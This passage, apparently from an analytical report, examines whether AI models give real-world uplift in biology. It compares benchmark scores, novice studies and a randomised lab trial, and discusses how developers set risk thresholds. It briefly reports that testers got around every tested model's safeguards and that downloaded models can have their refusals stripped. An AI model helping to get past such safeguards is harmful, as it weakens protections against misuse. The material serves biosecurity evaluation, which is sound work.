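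ProtocolQA is the exception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that release, scored 43.5%, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 41.4%. Both are well below the expert threshold of 54%, although the test uses common published protocols. A model can beat most virologists at troubleshooting unusual experiments and still trail a good scientist at finding errors in standard ones. Many scientists have used the standard procedures themselves, so models may outperform experts mainly on problems that an individual expert has little experience with. The different formats could also explain some of the difference between the two results, since ProtocolQA requires a short written answer and the virology test requires selecting from a list.

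### The novice study

If a model's knowledge is useful, people who lack that knowledge should do better when they have the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight sets of biology tasks. The ten participants who answered written questions had mostly studied subjects such as English, film, psychology and communications. Each alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet, which cancels out some of the differences between people. The 47 who did the computer tasks had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and each worked either with AI models or with only the internet.

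Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also request one long research report an hour from Gemini Deep Research. The researchers who collected the answers couldn't see the answer keys to the unpublished tests.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer compared with novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did better on seven of the eight sets. The biggest gain was on ABC-Bench's DNA-design task, where novices with models averaged 77.8% and those without averaged 16.7%. The biologists Liu and colleagues recruited for that task averaged 33%.

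On the written tests, the researchers could also compare the novices with experts, with models working alone, or with both:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, whole test) | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
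| LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's practical biology questions | 42.2% | 60.5% | Not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | Not given |

Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the individual leads are less certain than that suggests. Two people attempted each of the 60 virology tasks, so roughly 60 of the answers came from people using models. With that many answers, their score of 27.7% has a 95% interval from about 18% to 40%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. The intervals for the other two SecureBio tests, with 40 tasks each, also include the expert scores, although the novices led by ten points on human pathogens and trailed by seven on molecular biology. A safer conclusion is that novices with models did about as well as experts without them.

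The gap between novices with and without models is much more certain. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without, a difference of about three and a half times its standard error.

### What it means to beat an expert who scores 22%

On 100 virology questions, the experts would get about 22 right and the novices with models about 28. Neither group would satisfy a virologist who needed advice on fixing an experiment, so "novices beat experts" suggests more competence than either group showed. The novices also had much more time for each question.

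Most of the novices' success came from the models. A novice who submitted o3's answer each time would probably have scored about 44%, so the novices lost around 16 points by choosing the wrong model, asking badly or overruling a correct answer. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, but beginners often can't tell which of two answers is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models scored higher.

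The novices beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggested this was because working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. Another possible reason is that a few participants found the questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for that test early.

Models didn't help on one set, a long virology design exercise. Novices scored 58.2% on it without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the exercise, and they think this meant participants had to read rather than search. If they are right, some of the gain on the other tests came from finding the right source, and a model helps less when someone already has it. The evidence is weak because they also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

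Novices were also overconfident. When those using models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory, where a mistake can waste weeks, than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark.

### Whether good answers lead to successful laboratory work

The UK AI Security Institute has published the most favourable evidence that they do. It asked people without a scientific background to write an experimental protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Markers scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant an essential component was missing. The Institute then tried some protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

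How many people this helped depends on how many would have succeeded anyway, which the Institute's report doesn't give. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the group with models did. If 40% of the internet group did, the figure for the group with models would be about 76%.

The Institute also reported that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no comparison with novices who lacked a model. Motivated participants probably ask more questions and work harder, so the link between usage and success doesn't show that the model caused the success.

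A randomised trial gives a less favourable picture. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions.

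The five tasks stood for stages in producing a virus, one that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells, from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them. The researchers chose the models for their scores on tests that included ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and switched off the filters that block hazardous answers. One of the models was o3, so half the participants had the help of a system that outscored 94% of SecureBio's virologists.

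The researchers chose in advance, as their main measure, the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

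So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group would finish, or about 21 and nine people. The forecasts were too high for both groups, but much further off for the group with models.

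Other measures favoured the models slightly:

- In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier.
- The group with models had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

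Hong and colleagues made the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes no effect. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a fourfold gain like the one on written questions, but too strong if it means a doubling.

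### Why the written tests and the trial differ

Some knowledge is hard to pass on in writing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

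The models also made mistakes that the novices couldn't catch. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the requests were no more likely to be right. The UK AI Security Institute noticed a similar weakness in 2025. Models that answered biology questions better than experts still struggled to design a complete piece of DNA on a computer, partly because they joined sequences in the wrong order.

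Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the images in the virology test suggest that a photograph can matter a lot. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture, the opposite of what the Institute observed.

The cell culture result counts against the idea that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. More than half of the people without access to models succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. If novices can learn some laboratory skills from videos in a few weeks, a model's ability to describe those skills matters less than the tests imply.

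Errors also accumulate over a project. OpenAI gives this as a reason for setting high thresholds on some of its design tests, since one weak step can hold back the later ones. Suppose a project has ten steps, each needing one correct piece of advice, and a step visibly fails if the advice is wrong. The table shows the chance of finishing the project if the adviser is right as often as the virologists, o3 or GPT-6 Astra were on the virology test.

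| Adviser's accuracy | One attempt at each step | Up to three attempts at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (virologists) | almost zero | 0.2% |
| 44% (o3) | 0.03% | 14% |
| 58% (Astra, in SecureBio's testing) | 0.4% | 46% |

The table simplifies real projects, where advice that fails exact-match scoring may still be good enough and asking the same model again often produces the same mistake. But it suggests two reasons why a trial with novices could show little effect while the knowledge tests show a large one. First, with few attempts, almost nobody finishes, whichever adviser they have. Second, a beginner who can't tell that a step has failed, or why, doesn't benefit from extra attempts.

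### Whether newer models or better-trained users change the result

The trial ended in August 2025, and current models are much stronger. On SecureBio's virology test, o3 scored 43.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, but concludes that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

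Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. After testing GPT-5.6, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it also found weaknesses in the model's judgement.

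Trials can be made larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams of vetted non-experts. The study compares help from an unreleased model with help from the internet, so its result doesn't depend on how well a panel of experts scored.

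In cybersecurity, a model can often do the work itself, because the work takes place on a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Institute's simulated network without a person acting on its advice, but when a model answers a virology question, someone still has to do the lab work. Outperforming experts is therefore stronger evidence of practical ability in a test of breaking into networks than in a test of virology questions.

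### From laboratory skill to harm

Nobody can run an experiment on whether people with AI models cause more mass harm, so the evidence for this last assumption is indirect. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the stages separately. So completing every task would not show that someone could find the materials, set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish, which an attacker would also have to do unnoticed.

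Safeguards are another barrier, but knowledge tests usually leave them out because testers want to see what a model knows. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of their participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Those were mid-2025 models, and some of the tasks were ordinary laboratory questions that a model has little reason to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the expert time needed ranged from ten minutes for one model to over seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would presumably need much longer for the second model, even though both models might know more about virology than an expert does.

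Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggest that the public evidence is also incomplete. They discussed 16 uplift studies, six of them on biology. The people running three of the 16 did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. If the studies with the most worrying results are the most likely to stay private, the published ones understate the danger. Paskov and colleagues also note that test scores alone poorly predict what happens when people use a model.

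### Two readings of a low expert score

Some people would find o3's result more worrying because the virologists scored only 22%. Their low score shows that no single specialist can be relied on across a whole field, so a model that does fairly well everywhere provides a breadth of knowledge that previously required a team.

Suppose a project in the ten-niche model from earlier runs into ten problems, one in each niche. The strong specialist, who gets 60% in her own niche, would solve 1.5 of the ten on average. An AI model as accurate as o3 would solve about 4.4, and one as accurate as Astra would solve nearly six. Ten specialists, one from each niche, would solve six. If this is roughly right, the newest AI models come close to replacing the whole team on written problems. If specialists score below 60% in their own niches, the AI models compare even better.

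Others would find the result less worrying for the same reason. If virologists with years of laboratory experience mostly fail these questions, people can evidently do virology without knowing the answers. The questions may reflect the habits of a few laboratories, and a model that matches the answer key may have learned what question writers tend to agree on. Practising virologists would presumably score higher on a test more closely related to laboratory success.

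The laboratory trial is only weak evidence for this reading. Models chosen for their high test scores made little difference, but the participants were beginners who asked the models poor questions, missed the models' errors and had little practice at lab work, so even a perfect test of virology knowledge could have failed to predict their success. The models' results on troubleshooting tests written by other groups also count against the idea that they have merely learned one group's preferences.

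A narrower and stronger objection is that a timed question doesn't measure what practising virologists can do over several days, when they can ask colleagues, repeat experiments and look up details. Their 22% score is probably a poor measure of how often they eventually fix their own experiments. If so, the gap between 22% and 58% overstates how much better a model is than a virologist at getting an experiment to work, although the model may still be the better source of quick advice.

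Researchers could test whether scores on written questions reflect practical skill by giving working scientists both the questions and a set of real failed experiments to fix, then checking whether those who score higher fix more experiments. A strong correlation would support using the scores as a sign of practical skill. If there were no correlation, a model's lead over experts on the questions would be almost no evidence of its laboratory skill.

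### How developers act on the scores

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High after it passed three of the four expert scores that serve as "indicative thresholds", but added that further laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion. Using the expert scores to trigger safeguards, rather than as proof of danger, is about as much as the evidence supports.

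Anthropic relies more on trials with people. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation in 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic tested how well biologists with PhDs could write protocols for virology work and for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. In such a trial, experts are potential users of the model, so nobody has to decide which score represents "the expert".

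Reflection had similar results to OpenAI but reached the opposite conclusion. Beam beat the expert reference on all four knowledge tests, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited". It notes that the tests don't measure laboratory execution or how much the model would improve a user's performance.

The report also compares Beam throughout with 12 models that anyone can download, so Reflection may have been asking what Beam adds to the models already available. That is a reasonable question about one release, but if every developer asks only that, the knowledge available to everybody can rise a long way through releases that each count as a limited change. The difference between the companies also matters because OpenAI can keep its safeguards around a model that it runs itself, while people who download a model can cheaply remove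 its trained refusals, as the UK AI Security Institute has found.

### When every model passes the expert line

All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the 31% expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Because none scored below it, the reference can no longer distinguish models that might be dangerous from those that aren't, or offer reassurance about any of them.

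The ranking above the line doesn't settle much either. Beam came first, but the top five models were within one point of each other on a test of 100 questions, where the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points. Beam came eighth on both the molecular biology test and World-Class Biology, and eleventh on two ABC-Bench tasks, in which models use software tools instead of answering questions. Its first place is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on practical digital work.

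An expert baseline can also come from a different set of questions than the model answered. Reflection used only the 107 text-only questions of the 279 in the newest version of the virology test, and it gave the experts' score on that subset as 21.1%. The figure is therefore neither a misprint for 22.1% nor a baseline carried over from the full test.

OpenAI reused an expert baseline in its GPT-5.6 card, which describes a set of 350 virology questions but compares the models with virologists who had answered questions from a set of 322. If the larger set simply added 28 questions, the experts' average on it could be anywhere from about 20% to 28%, depending on how they would have done on the new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, well above that range, but the difference could have mattered a year or two earlier, when models were scoring in the twenties and thirties.

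Some tests also seem unable to measure further improvement. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. OpenAI no longer uses an expert score as the bar for its next rating, Critical, which covers models that could help an expert create a new kind of highly dangerous threat, or do the whole job without a person.

In three new tests for the rating, models predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussions, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a simple statistical prediction. In one test, models predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, and also missed the other two thresholds. Unlike a colleague's preferred answer, a laboratory measurement can't reflect one person's idiosyncrasies, but the thresholds are still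 opinions about how much predictive skill would be dangerous, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.
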